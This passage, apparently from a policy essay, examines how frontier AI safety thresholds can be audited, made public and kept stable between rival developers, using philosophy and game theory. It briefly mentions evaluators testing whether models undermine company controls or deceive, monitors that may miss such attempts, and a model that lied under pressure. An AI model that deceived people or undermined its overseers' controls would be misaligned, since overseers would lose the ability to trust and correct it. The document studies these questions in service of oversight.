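| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; an interface to the model and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to elicit; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | At least several months; deeper model access, compute records and staff interviews | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
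| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed threshold | Collusion, or tampering with chips or monitoring equipment |
| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

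The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but probably not fraud. In January 2026, only level 1 was achievable. The paper projected that level 2 would be ready by the middle of the year, and that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

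An auditor therefore can't rule out a secret run above a compute threshold until level 3, even though compute is the most objective of the three kinds of threshold. At the two lower levels, an auditor can still confirm that a declared run exceeded the threshold. A rival government might not accept even level 3, because the auditor would still be assuming that the monitoring equipment worked as intended. Brundage and colleagues think level 4 may be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

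The paper's very rough estimate is that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer, so giving outsiders access to its secrets may be the greater obstacle. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI developers and have an interest in the growth of auditing. Not every contributor endorses every claim.

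### Outside evaluators in the companies' offices

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may redact some information, including customer data and some details of model architecture.

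Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm it had already named as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's independence is easier to question because Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

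OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models undermine the company's controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and is planning a separate test of its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing selected tests of deception and similar behaviour.
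- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Its staff can study at least one unreleased model but can't publish any results about it. If that model had crossed a threshold, the finding would go to OpenAI's board committee but not to the public. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and may say which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

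Access to employees is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

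*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed their account. Either way, evaluators who rely on interviews need employees to believe that speaking is safe.

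### Checking the process behind a judgement

Defenders of judgement-based thresholds can reply that auditors don't need to verify the conclusion that a risk is acceptable. Even if they can't, they can confirm that the company ran the tests it reported, considered unfavourable evidence and obtained the approvals its policy requires. Level 2 audits are meant to support findings of this kind.

Auditors can also break a broad judgement into claims that evidence could disprove, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use. A single log of an attempt would refute this claim, but an absence of such logs might only mean that the monitors missed an attempt.

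METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of how much such an audit can reveal. From mid-August to late October, METR analysed internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This project began before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

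Only someone who had both the public statement and the private analysis could have noticed that the statement conveyed more confidence than the analysis supported. But comparing them did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Based on her own reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

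The remaining uncertainty resembles the dispute over Soviet tests. METR later estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. Even if the policy set the threshold at exactly two, an auditor could not tell from this estimate whether the company was above or below it.

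The public also has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes donations and is not paid by developers, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models.

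A company can follow every step that a process audit checks and still reach the wrong answer, as the German banks did with their approved risk models. The audit also needs definite steps to check. If a policy asks only for an overall judgement, as xAI's now does, an auditor has almost nothing to compare the company's conduct with.

OpenAI's September guidelines give outsiders more to check. An auditor could confirm that the required dissent and the training team's reply existed before the run went ahead. The auditor would still have to judge whether the reply was good enough, but could publish that judgement, as METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold.

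## Does publicity make a threshold more legitimate?

An auditor can check a threshold and report only to the company's board, as Transluce will do with any results about the unreleased model it studies at OpenAI. That might be enough to catch a mistake, but the people the model could harm would learn nothing, and most of them never agreed to the risk. Publicity is the requirement that a rule, its reasons and its application be open to those it affects. Philosophers have linked publicity to legitimacy, which here means that people have good reason to accept a rule's authority even if they would have chosen a different one.

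### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. He took it as a sign of injustice if someone has to hide a principle because announcing it would make everyone resist. One of his examples is a state that signs a treaty while privately reserving the right to break it if its survival is at stake. If the state announced this, other states would avoid an alliance with it.

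A developer could fail the test in much the same way. Suppose its real principle is to keep a safety threshold until one of its models is about to cross it, and then loosen the threshold. If the developer published that principle, nobody would find the threshold reassuring.

The policy "We will release a model when we judge the risk acceptable" easily passes Kant's publicity test, because a developer can announce it and still act on it, and xAI has published something close to it. The test therefore doesn't rule out judgement-based thresholds, but passing it doesn't show that a threshold is fair. Kant called the test "only negative" and observed that a party with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal its plans. By the same reasoning, a company that nobody can stop could announce almost any policy and still carry it out.

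The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes two further problems. First, the result depends on how generally one states the principle. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, they would find nobody there, but that doesn't make the raid unjust, and a general policy of surprise raids could be public. Second, a plan that fails when announced might be fragile rather than unjust. The philosopher David Luban suggests counting the failure as evidence of injustice only if it happens at least partly for morally good reasons. The developer with the disposable threshold meets that condition, because people would be right to stop relying on the threshold.

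### Fuller's king and Rawls's three levels

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, described in *The Morality of Law* (1964) an imaginary king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex writes a code and promises to decide cases by it, but keeps it secret. In another, he publishes a code and then gives judgments that bear no relation to it. Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures. The two that concern publicity most directly are promulgation, which means making rules available to the people subject to them, and congruence between the declared rule and what officials actually do.

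Fuller knew that most people never read the law. He thought governments should publish it anyway, because a few people will read it, because the public can then criticise it, and because officials could ignore an unpublished law without anyone noticing.

Developers largely satisfy promulgation by publishing their frameworks. Congruence between those frameworks and what developers do is harder to establish when the threshold is a matter of judgement. If a company promises to release only models whose risk it finds acceptable, outsiders who can't see its internal documents can hardly show that it broke the promise, as with the imaginary rule about securing model weights.

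Fuller thought lawmakers could sometimes make laws clearer without numbers, by borrowing common-sense standards from ordinary life. He also warned that false precision can do more damage than honest vagueness.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished three levels of publicity. At the first level, citizens accept the same principles of justice, know that others accept them, and can see that their main institutions satisfy them. The second level covers the general beliefs that support those principles, such as beliefs about how institutions work. Citizens can share these beliefs because they rest on accepted methods of inquiry. The third level is the full justification, which Rawls thought had to be available to anyone who wanted to study it, though he didn't expect everyone to do so.

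Rawls wrote about a society's basic institutions, so applying his levels to a company's release policy is only an analogy. For a safety threshold, the first level would cover the threshold itself and whether the developer met it. The second would cover the threat models, test methods and data behind it. The third would cover why this amount of risk is acceptable, given who benefits and who is exposed.

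A compute threshold can do well at the first level and badly at the third. The EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations is exact, but Sara Hooker complained that nobody had justified choosing that number over another. A long published risk assessment can have the opposite problem, because it may explain the developer's reasoning in detail without letting readers tell whether the model was within any limit.

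### The argument for objective thresholds

Fuller and Rawls provide the materials for an argument that publicity favours objective thresholds:

1. People exposed to a serious risk should be able to see the rule that protects them and whether the developer followed it.
2. An objective threshold lets them see both.
3. A judgement-based threshold lets them see only the developer's announcement that the risk is acceptable.
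4. An objective threshold is therefore more legitimate, if the two are otherwise equally good.

Premise 1 is too strong if it means that each person must be able to check personally. Airline passengers can't measure an aircraft's failure rate, but few people think this makes aircraft certification illegitimate. Passengers rely on a regulator that answers to an elected government. A more plausible requirement is that someone independent can check on the public's behalf and is free to say what they find. But judgement-based thresholds can meet this requirement too, because an independent inspector can examine a judgement.

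Premise 2 is true only of objective thresholds that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can't verify a compute count when only the developer has the records, and they couldn't test xAI's old limit on answering restricted queries, even though they could see it.

Premise 3 does not account for published reasons. Courts routinely apply vague tests such as "reasonable care", but they hear evidence in public, explain their decisions and allow appeals. A developer could similarly publish the evidence for a release and its answers to the main objections. John Stuart Mill thought that merely having to account for their conduct gave people a powerful reason to behave in a way they could decently explain.

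Published reasons help much less if they don't constrain the next decision. In Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law*, King Rex tries deciding each year's disputes after the year has ended. He gives full reasons but says they won't control future cases, so his subjects still can't plan. Similarly, a developer might release one model because it failed a dangerous-capability test, then release the next although it passed. Even if the developer explains both decisions, it hasn't given the public a rule. It should at least have to say why the old reason no longer applies.

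Even if the first three premises are true, the argument favours an objective threshold only when the threshold identifies danger about as well as a judgement would. A developer could promise never to train a model with more than 10³⁰ operations, which is ten thousand times the American threshold of 10²⁶. Everyone could understand the promise, and the developer could keep it for years without making anybody safer. The developer that a threshold is meant to restrain may also have chosen it. Readers could see that xAI's limit allowed a model to lie under pressure almost half the time, but they had no say in setting it.

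So publicity supports the narrower conclusion that outsiders have a reason to prefer an objective threshold if it identifies danger about as well as a judgement-based one and is the only one of the two they can verify.

### Measurable proxies and good faith

Rawls wanted principles of justice to govern the distribution of things like income and opportunity rather than welfare, partly because nobody can measure welfare accurately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought public rules should be definite enough for people to know what they require, and that others should be able to verify compliance. Income is an imperfect guide to how well someone's life is going, much as compute is an imperfect guide to risk, but Rawls accepted the less direct measure because citizens could use it to judge their institutions together.

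The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a duty can be real even if nobody can say exactly what it demands. In Britain during the Second World War, people expected one another to "do their bit", though nobody could have stated precisely how much sacrifice this required, and some couldn't tell whether they were doing enough. Cohen thought it would be absurd to reject the duty for that reason. What mattered was that people across society made a reasonably effective effort in good faith.

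Defenders of public rules can answer that precision matters more when compliance is burdensome relative to the good it does, because without a clear standard a conscientious person may give up far more than fairness requires. This answer has some force for developers, since delaying a frontier model can be very expensive. But the benefit could also be enormous if the delay prevented a catastrophe.

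The case for relying on good faith is also weaker in frontier AI than in Cohen's example, because the British were largely protecting themselves and one another, whereas a developer is mainly protecting strangers and earns money if it decides that it has done enough.

The number of developers matters too. A clean street shows that most people aren't littering, even if nobody has watched any particular person. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, and one of them could cause serious harm alone, so the public needs to know whether each company complies, not just whether most do.

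### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

One serious opponent of publicity was Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by their effect on general happiness. He argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an action can be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. For example, he thought an occasional lie might do more good than harm, but if everyone accepted such lies as legitimate, the general feeling against lying would weaken and people would lie far too often. He concluded that the belief that secrecy can justify an action should itself be kept fairly secret.

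A safety regulator could reason in the same way. It might publish a strict limit but privately let one unusually careful developer exceed it, because a public exception would encourage careless developers to demand the same treatment. If the regulator is right about that developer, the secret exception may well produce a better result than a rule without exceptions.

Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he criticised its indifference to social transparency. A small elite knows the real justification for the rules, while everyone else lives by beliefs that the elite considers useful but doesn't share. In the regulator's case, the public would think that the limit protected it, when its protection actually depended on an official's private opinion of one company.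 If that opinion was wrong, nobody outside the regulator would know to correct it.

Luban also objects on practical grounds that even if only a few people are wise enough to handle exceptions, the people in charge may not be among them. Whether they are depends on how they reached their positions. Executives of AI companies usually do so by building successful products and raising money, which is weak evidence that they are good at deciding what risks other people should bear.

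The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in 2010, and Brad Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). Hooker holds that moral rules must be suitable for wide recognition, for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others. A secret exception to a safety limit fails the last condition, because the regulator can't use it to justify its behaviour to the people exposed to the extra risk.

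Some exceptions can be public. The negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty agreed in advance on an allowance for slight breaches. A regulator can likewise publish the conditions for an exemption and the name of each company that receives one. If it fears that others will exploit the exemption, it can make the conditions stricter.

### What developers may redact

Some secrecy protects the people at risk. A full account of how a model helped a novice make a pathogen could help another novice do the same, and publishing test questions lets developers train models on the answers. But a developer that can withhold this information can also hide an embarrassing result.

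*From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares the disclosure rules in several frameworks. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations in the risk categories it tracks and its reasons for deployment, but may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. Google DeepMind publishes reports on its models but reserves some disclosures for governments or other organisations when a model poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety. Anthropic has published principles for redaction and provides for public comments from outside reviewers. Samadi argues that such frameworks leave judgement in safety decisions but make it reviewable by recording who assessed the evidence and who accepted the remaining risk.

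Kant's test is more useful for redactions than it was for thresholds. A developer can openly say that it removes details that would help someone build a weapon, and the people at risk have good reason to agree. If it admitted to removing whatever would make a release look reckless, readers would distrust every redaction and the policy would fail. Redacting trade secrets falls between the two. A developer can announce that policy without defeating it, but the secrecy mainly benefits the company, so people exposed to the risk have less reason to accept it.

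Freedom-of-information law offers a model for the hardest cases. An American agency may sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Whether the document exists stays secret, but the government can still publish the grounds on which agencies may refuse, and procedures can limit such refusals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Sidgwick's kind of secrecy, because nobody hides that the state sometimes acts on secret grounds.

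Redaction weakens a judgement-based threshold more than an objective one. If a trusted inspector confirms that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, the public learns something definite even if the company's records stay confidential. A judgement that risk is acceptable depends on the strength of the evidence, so a reader who can't see the evidence is left with only the conclusion. An independent reviewer can partly make up for this, as METR did at Anthropic. Readers could at least learn that someone outside the company disagreed with it, even if they couldn't tell who was right.

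Complete openness could also make the judgement worse. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that central bankers concerned about their careers were less willing to disagree when the bank published records of their meetings. The colleague who has to write a dissent under OpenAI's guidelines for training runs could be similarly reluctant to disagree if the records were public. A developer could publish the substance of the dissent and the reply to it without naming the author or releasing a transcript.

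### What experts want from thresholds

In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, which measured agreement on a scale from −2 to 2, experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies alone set them (−1.43).

Support for quantitative thresholds was much weaker, and 32.2% of respondents were neutral about them, the largest neutral share for any statement. Outsiders can sometimes verify compliance with a threshold that involves no number. For example, if a rule requires developers to give each model to an accredited tester before releasing it to the public, the tester knows whether the developer complied.

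The survey suggests that experts support verification by outsiders more strongly than publicity. Verification by accredited third parties scored 1.28. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the experts wanted the company to tell an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04). A more general statement, that companies should publicly disclose when they exceed thresholds, scored 0.81. An expert could have agreed strongly that thresholds should be verifiable while wanting the audits to be confidential.

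The survey has limits beyond its sample. Only 116 of the 166 participants finished it. About 160 answered the question about the qualities of thresholds, and fewer than 130 answered the one about who should set them. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have suggested to respondents that thresholds were. The experts also rated each statement separately, so none of them had to choose between a number that outsiders can't check and a judgement that outsiders can.

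Expert agreement can't establish legitimacy either, because most people exposed to the risk aren't experts. A parallel public consultation drew only 45 participants. Most of those who discussed compute thresholds said regulators shouldn't use them alone.

### Who should set the threshold

The experts disliked leaving the decision to any single party.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---:|
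| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The panels in the survey would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks. However, the experts gave the highest score to input from academic and research institutions (1.43) and rated input from AI companies (1.12) slightly above input from the people most affected (1.04). Input from the general public scored 0.66, and some respondents worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

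Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, instead favour having private standards bodies write voluntary rules through open discussion among companies, academics and civil society. They concede that this process may have a democratic deficit and that industry may capture it, but argue that it should not be compared with an ideal that no institution can achieve. The people with the most technical expertise often have interests that differ from the public's, while those best placed to represent society's values tend to lack the expertise to write workable rules.

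A standards body can settle how to count operations in a training run or how long testers should spend trying to elicit a capability, but it has no special authority to decide what chance of a catastrophe the public should accept. A legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, has a better claim to decide that, though many people whom a frontier model could harm live in other countries and can't vote for that legislature.

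### What each kind of threshold must disclose

The body that sets a compute threshold should publish the number, the rules for counting compute, the reason for choosing that number and the date of the next review. Each developer should disclose which of its models are above the threshold. It can keep a model's exact compute total confidential if an independent inspector has confirmed whether it exceeds the threshold. These disclosures reveal little that would help an attacker, so a developer would need an unusually good reason to refuse to make them.

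Capability thresholds require more secrecy, because the test questions may be dangerous and lose their value once published. The developer can still describe the threat model in general terms and publish the pass mark before testing begins, so readers know it didn't move the mark after seeing the result. It should also report how hard the testers tried and what the test could not rule out. Independent specialists should see the questions and say publicly whether the test measures the capability the developer says it measures.

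A judgement that risk is acceptable needs the fullest disclosure because readers have no test result to rely on instead. The developer should publish its main evidence, the most serious objection and how it responds, and the names of those who made the decision and what they stood to gain. It should also say beforehand what finding would lead it to hold the model back, and explain any later departure from the reasons it gave. If it must redact the evidence, an outside reviewer should be free to say publicly that the conclusion doesn't follow. A developer that allows none of this may still have judged the risk correctly, but the public has no reason beyond the developer's word to accept the decision.

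## Does common knowledge make a standard more stable?

A developer's public disclosures also reach its rivals and can change what they do. Most developers would presumably prefer an industry in which everyone takes precautions to one in which nobody does. But a developer that expects the others to cut corners may do the same, so a voluntary standard can fail even if every developer likes it. Whether the standard lasts depends partly on what each developer expects the others to do, and on what it thinks they expect it to do.

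### Knowing that others know

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each heard that their instructor will be late, but who may each think that nobody else has heard. Once a student says it aloud in class, they all know that the others know.

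An announcement like this can change behaviour even if it tells nobody anything new about the world. Suppose two diners both have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. A cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will ring a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. Each diner already knew that the other was messy, so neither moves at the first ring. But each can then reason that if her own face were clean, the other diner would have known she was the messy one and wiped her face. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have learned anything from the other's failure to move.

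Common knowledge is central to the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). People drive on the right because they expect others to, and they would drive on the left if others did. Lewis thought such a habit was a convention only if these facts about it were common knowledge.

The mathematician Robert Aumann formally defined common knowledge in 1976. A fact is common knowledge if a public event that guarantees it has occurred, and an event is public if it can't happen without everyone knowing that it has happened. Aumann also proved that two rational people who start with the same beliefs can't have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to the same event. If developers openly and persistently disagree about a risk, they must therefore have started with different beliefs, or at least one of them isn't reasoning as Aumann's theorem requires. Publishing their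 estimates won't necessarily make them agree.

Michael Chwe, a political scientist, applied the idea to ceremonies and advertising in *Rational Ritual* (2001). Apple introduced the Macintosh in 1984 with an advertisement during the Super Bowl. A computer is more useful if many other people buy it, and each viewer knew that millions of others were watching. Letters to every household could have described the computer equally well, but the recipients wouldn't have known who else had received one.

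### Two developers who would both rather be careful

In this example, two developers, North and South, must each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is North's payoff and the second is South's.

| | South restrains | South races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **North restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **North races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither developer gains by switching if both restrain themselves, because racing alone yields 3 instead of 4, or if both race, because restraint alone yields nothing. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although both developers prefer mutual restraint.

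Let p be the probability North gives to South holding back. North's expected payoff is 4p if it holds back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it races. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. If North thinks there is a 60% chance that South will hold back, it will race, even though it wants both to hold back. South faces the same calculation, so North also has to consider how confident South is that North will hold back.

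Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the same comparison in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, using variables instead of numbers. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely: greater trust (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from being the only one to hold back, a smaller gain from exploiting a rival's restraint, and a worse outcome when everybody races. In the game above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favours cooperation lowers the required confidence from 2/3 to 1/2. A government that fined reckless developers could therefore stabilise a standard without making anyone more trusting.

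The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list several simplifications in their model. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, and it assumes that companies choose deliberately and perfectly understand what each other has done. It also concentrates on pessimistic cases in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They point out that if an agreement is unclear, companies may have no "bright line" between keeping it and breaking it to respond to.

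### Twenty confirmations and still racing

North and South might try to reassure each other in private. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that people can exchange many confirmations and still be in a very different position from people who have common knowledge.

His example can be adapted to the two developers. Suppose there is a 49% chance that a new training method is dangerous, and only North can tell. If the method is safe, both do best by racing. If it is dangerous, the payoffs in the table apply. When North finds danger, its computer automatically notifies South's. South's computer confirms receipt, North's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and each developer sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

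If South receives nothing, the method is 99% likely to be safe, so South races. Suppose North has sent its warning and heard nothing back. Either the warning got lost, which had a 1% chance, or South's reply did, which had a 0.99% chance. North therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that South never received the warning and will race. The chance that South will hold back is below one half, and North needs it to be 2/3, so North races too.

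South then faces the same problem one step later. If it received the warning but no answer to its confirmation, the confirmation probably got lost. If so, North is racing and South should race too. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. When the method is dangerous, there is an 82% chance that at least 20 messages get through, yet two perfectly rational developers still race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof* sets out the full induction, with the same starting odds of 51 to 49.

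Rubinstein himself called the e-mail game paradoxical, and real executives would probably trust each other after a few messages. In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, Binmore (2008) argues more broadly that a large society can hardly ever achieve common knowledge in the strict sense, yet has plenty of working conventions. He attributes much of the e-mail game's force to an unnecessary simplifying assumption.

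North and South need only a weaker condition than common knowledge. Each must be at least 2/3 confident that the method is dangerous, at least 2/3 confident that the other is this confident, and so on. Game theorists call this common p-belief. A public warning can produce it even if developers sometimes miss the warning. If each developer has a 95% chance of seeing it, one that has seen it can be 95% sure that the other has too, and can expect the other to be equally sure. With e-mail, the developer waiting for the next reply always has a specific reason to think that its last message got lost.

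Private talks don't become much more reliable when more companies take part. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of three or more whose members meet openly but never all at once. So meetings between pairs of developers may be a poor substitute for one announcement they all hear.

### Conspicuous lines

An announcement works only if people know what it commits them to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a plan. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither was inherently the best choice, but each person picked what seemed likely to stand out to the other. Such an answer is now called a focal point.

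Schelling thought limits in war worked in much the same way. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. No authority could have enforced the ban, but the armies of the Second World War mostly refrained from using gas against each other. "No gas" is a simple rule. A rule allowing a little gas would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which the two sides could not have negotiated while fighting.

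One reason to prefer some objective thresholds to others is that developers are more likely to converge on them. A limit of 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations is as exact as one of 10²⁶, but two developers choosing a limit without discussing it would be far more likely to settle on the round number. Sara Hooker's criticism that nobody has justified choosing such numbers matters less here, because a focal point only has to be the line that everyone expects. A rule without a number can also stand out. Developers could spot a breach more easily if they had agreed never to publish the weights of certain models than if they had agreed to publish them "responsibly".

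A threshold that others can observe helps North predict South because it removes one source of doubt. Suppose North is 80% sure that South intends to keep its word. If South has promised to stop at a public line, and North can see where South is, North can be about 80% sure that South will stop, which is above 2/3. If South has instead promised to stop when it judges the risk unacceptable, North also has to guess what South will conclude. Even if North thinks an honest South would agree with it four times out of five, its confidence that South will stop falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. That is below 2/3, so North would race even though it thinks South is probably honest and sensible.

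A threshold doesn't make South honest, and a compute limit would reassure nobody if South kept its training records secret. The decision can also involve judgement. If North and South agreed to be bound by the same outside panel, and the panel announced its rulings publicly, each would know when the other was supposed to stop, even if the panel relied entirely on its members' opinions. Drivers similarly coordinate by a traffic light without knowing how the engineers chose its timing.

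### When cheating pays even if rivals comply

In the assurance game, a developer that is sure its rival will comply has no reason to cheat. Real developers may be more tempted. Suppose each developer earns 3 per period if both comply with a standard and 1 if both race, while a developer that secretly breaks the standard earns 5. The rival detects a breach with probability d, and once it does, both race permanently.

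Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period. Breaking the standard once brings an extra 2 immediately. If the rival detects the breach, the cheat earns 1 instead of 3 in every later period, and that loss is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Complying is at least as good when

d × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + d). A developer that planned to cheat in every period until its rival noticed would face the same condition.

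If detection is certain, even a fairly impatient developer, with a discount factor of 0.5, will comply. If a rival notices only a quarter of breaches, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. The chance that the race will soon be over has the same effect as impatience. A developer that values next year's profit at 95% of this year's, but sees a 30% chance that someone will have won by then, has an effective discount factor of about 0.67. It will comply only if rivals would catch at least about half of all breaches.

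False alarms make this harder. Suppose that in each period there is a probability f that someone wrongly concludes that a compliant developer has cheated, and that permanent racing follows. Compliance is now worth less, because good behaviour may not preserve the agreement. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2f)

where d is the chance that a real breach sets off an alarm. If d is 25% and f is 5%, the required discount factor rises from 0.8 to 0.87. If f reaches 12.5%, no developer will comply, however patient it is. Even a patient pair could expect an agreement with a 5% false-alarm rate to last only about 20 periods, or five years if each period is three months.

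Temporary punishment limits the damage from mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 25% chance of detection and no false alarms, six periods of racing after each detected breach would deter cheating. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop one error from starting a lasting cycle of distrust.

When a standard depends on each developer's judgement, a cheat can present a breach as a difference of opinion, which tends to lower d, and an honest difference of opinion can look like a breach, which tends to raise f. Detection also needs to be public. If North discovers a breach and starts racing without revealing its evidence, other developers can't tell whether North is responding to a breach or is itself breaching the standard.

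### What happens in models of an AI race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled a finite race between two teams in which the first to finish wins a large prize. In each round, the teams choose whether to follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. A team that ignores the precautions risks a disaster that wipes out its own gains.

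The outcome depends on that risk and on how much speed a team gains by being reckless. If reckless teams move 1.5 times as fast and the prize is very large, the model has three regions:

- When the risk of disaster is below about 33%, recklessness pays best for each team and for the pair.
- When it is between about 33% and 78%, both would do better if both were careful, but the population drifts towards recklessness.
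- When it is above about 78%, teams become careful without outside pressure.

The middle region contains both games above. At a risk between 33% and 67%, a team gains by being reckless even against a careful rival. From 67% to 78%, it would rather be careful if it could be sure the other team would be too, as in the assurance game. The population still moves towards recklessness in this range because a careful team does so badly against a reckless one.

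In the model from *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), starting carefully and then copying the rival's last move did not improve safety, although the threat of retaliation sustains compliance in the repeated game between North and South. This is presumably because the prize goes to whoever finishes first, so even a small early lead can be decisive, and a company that expects to win the whole prize has little to gain from future cooperation. The simulations set the prize at 10,000, while the two teams shared only about 400 from their intermediate products over the whole race.

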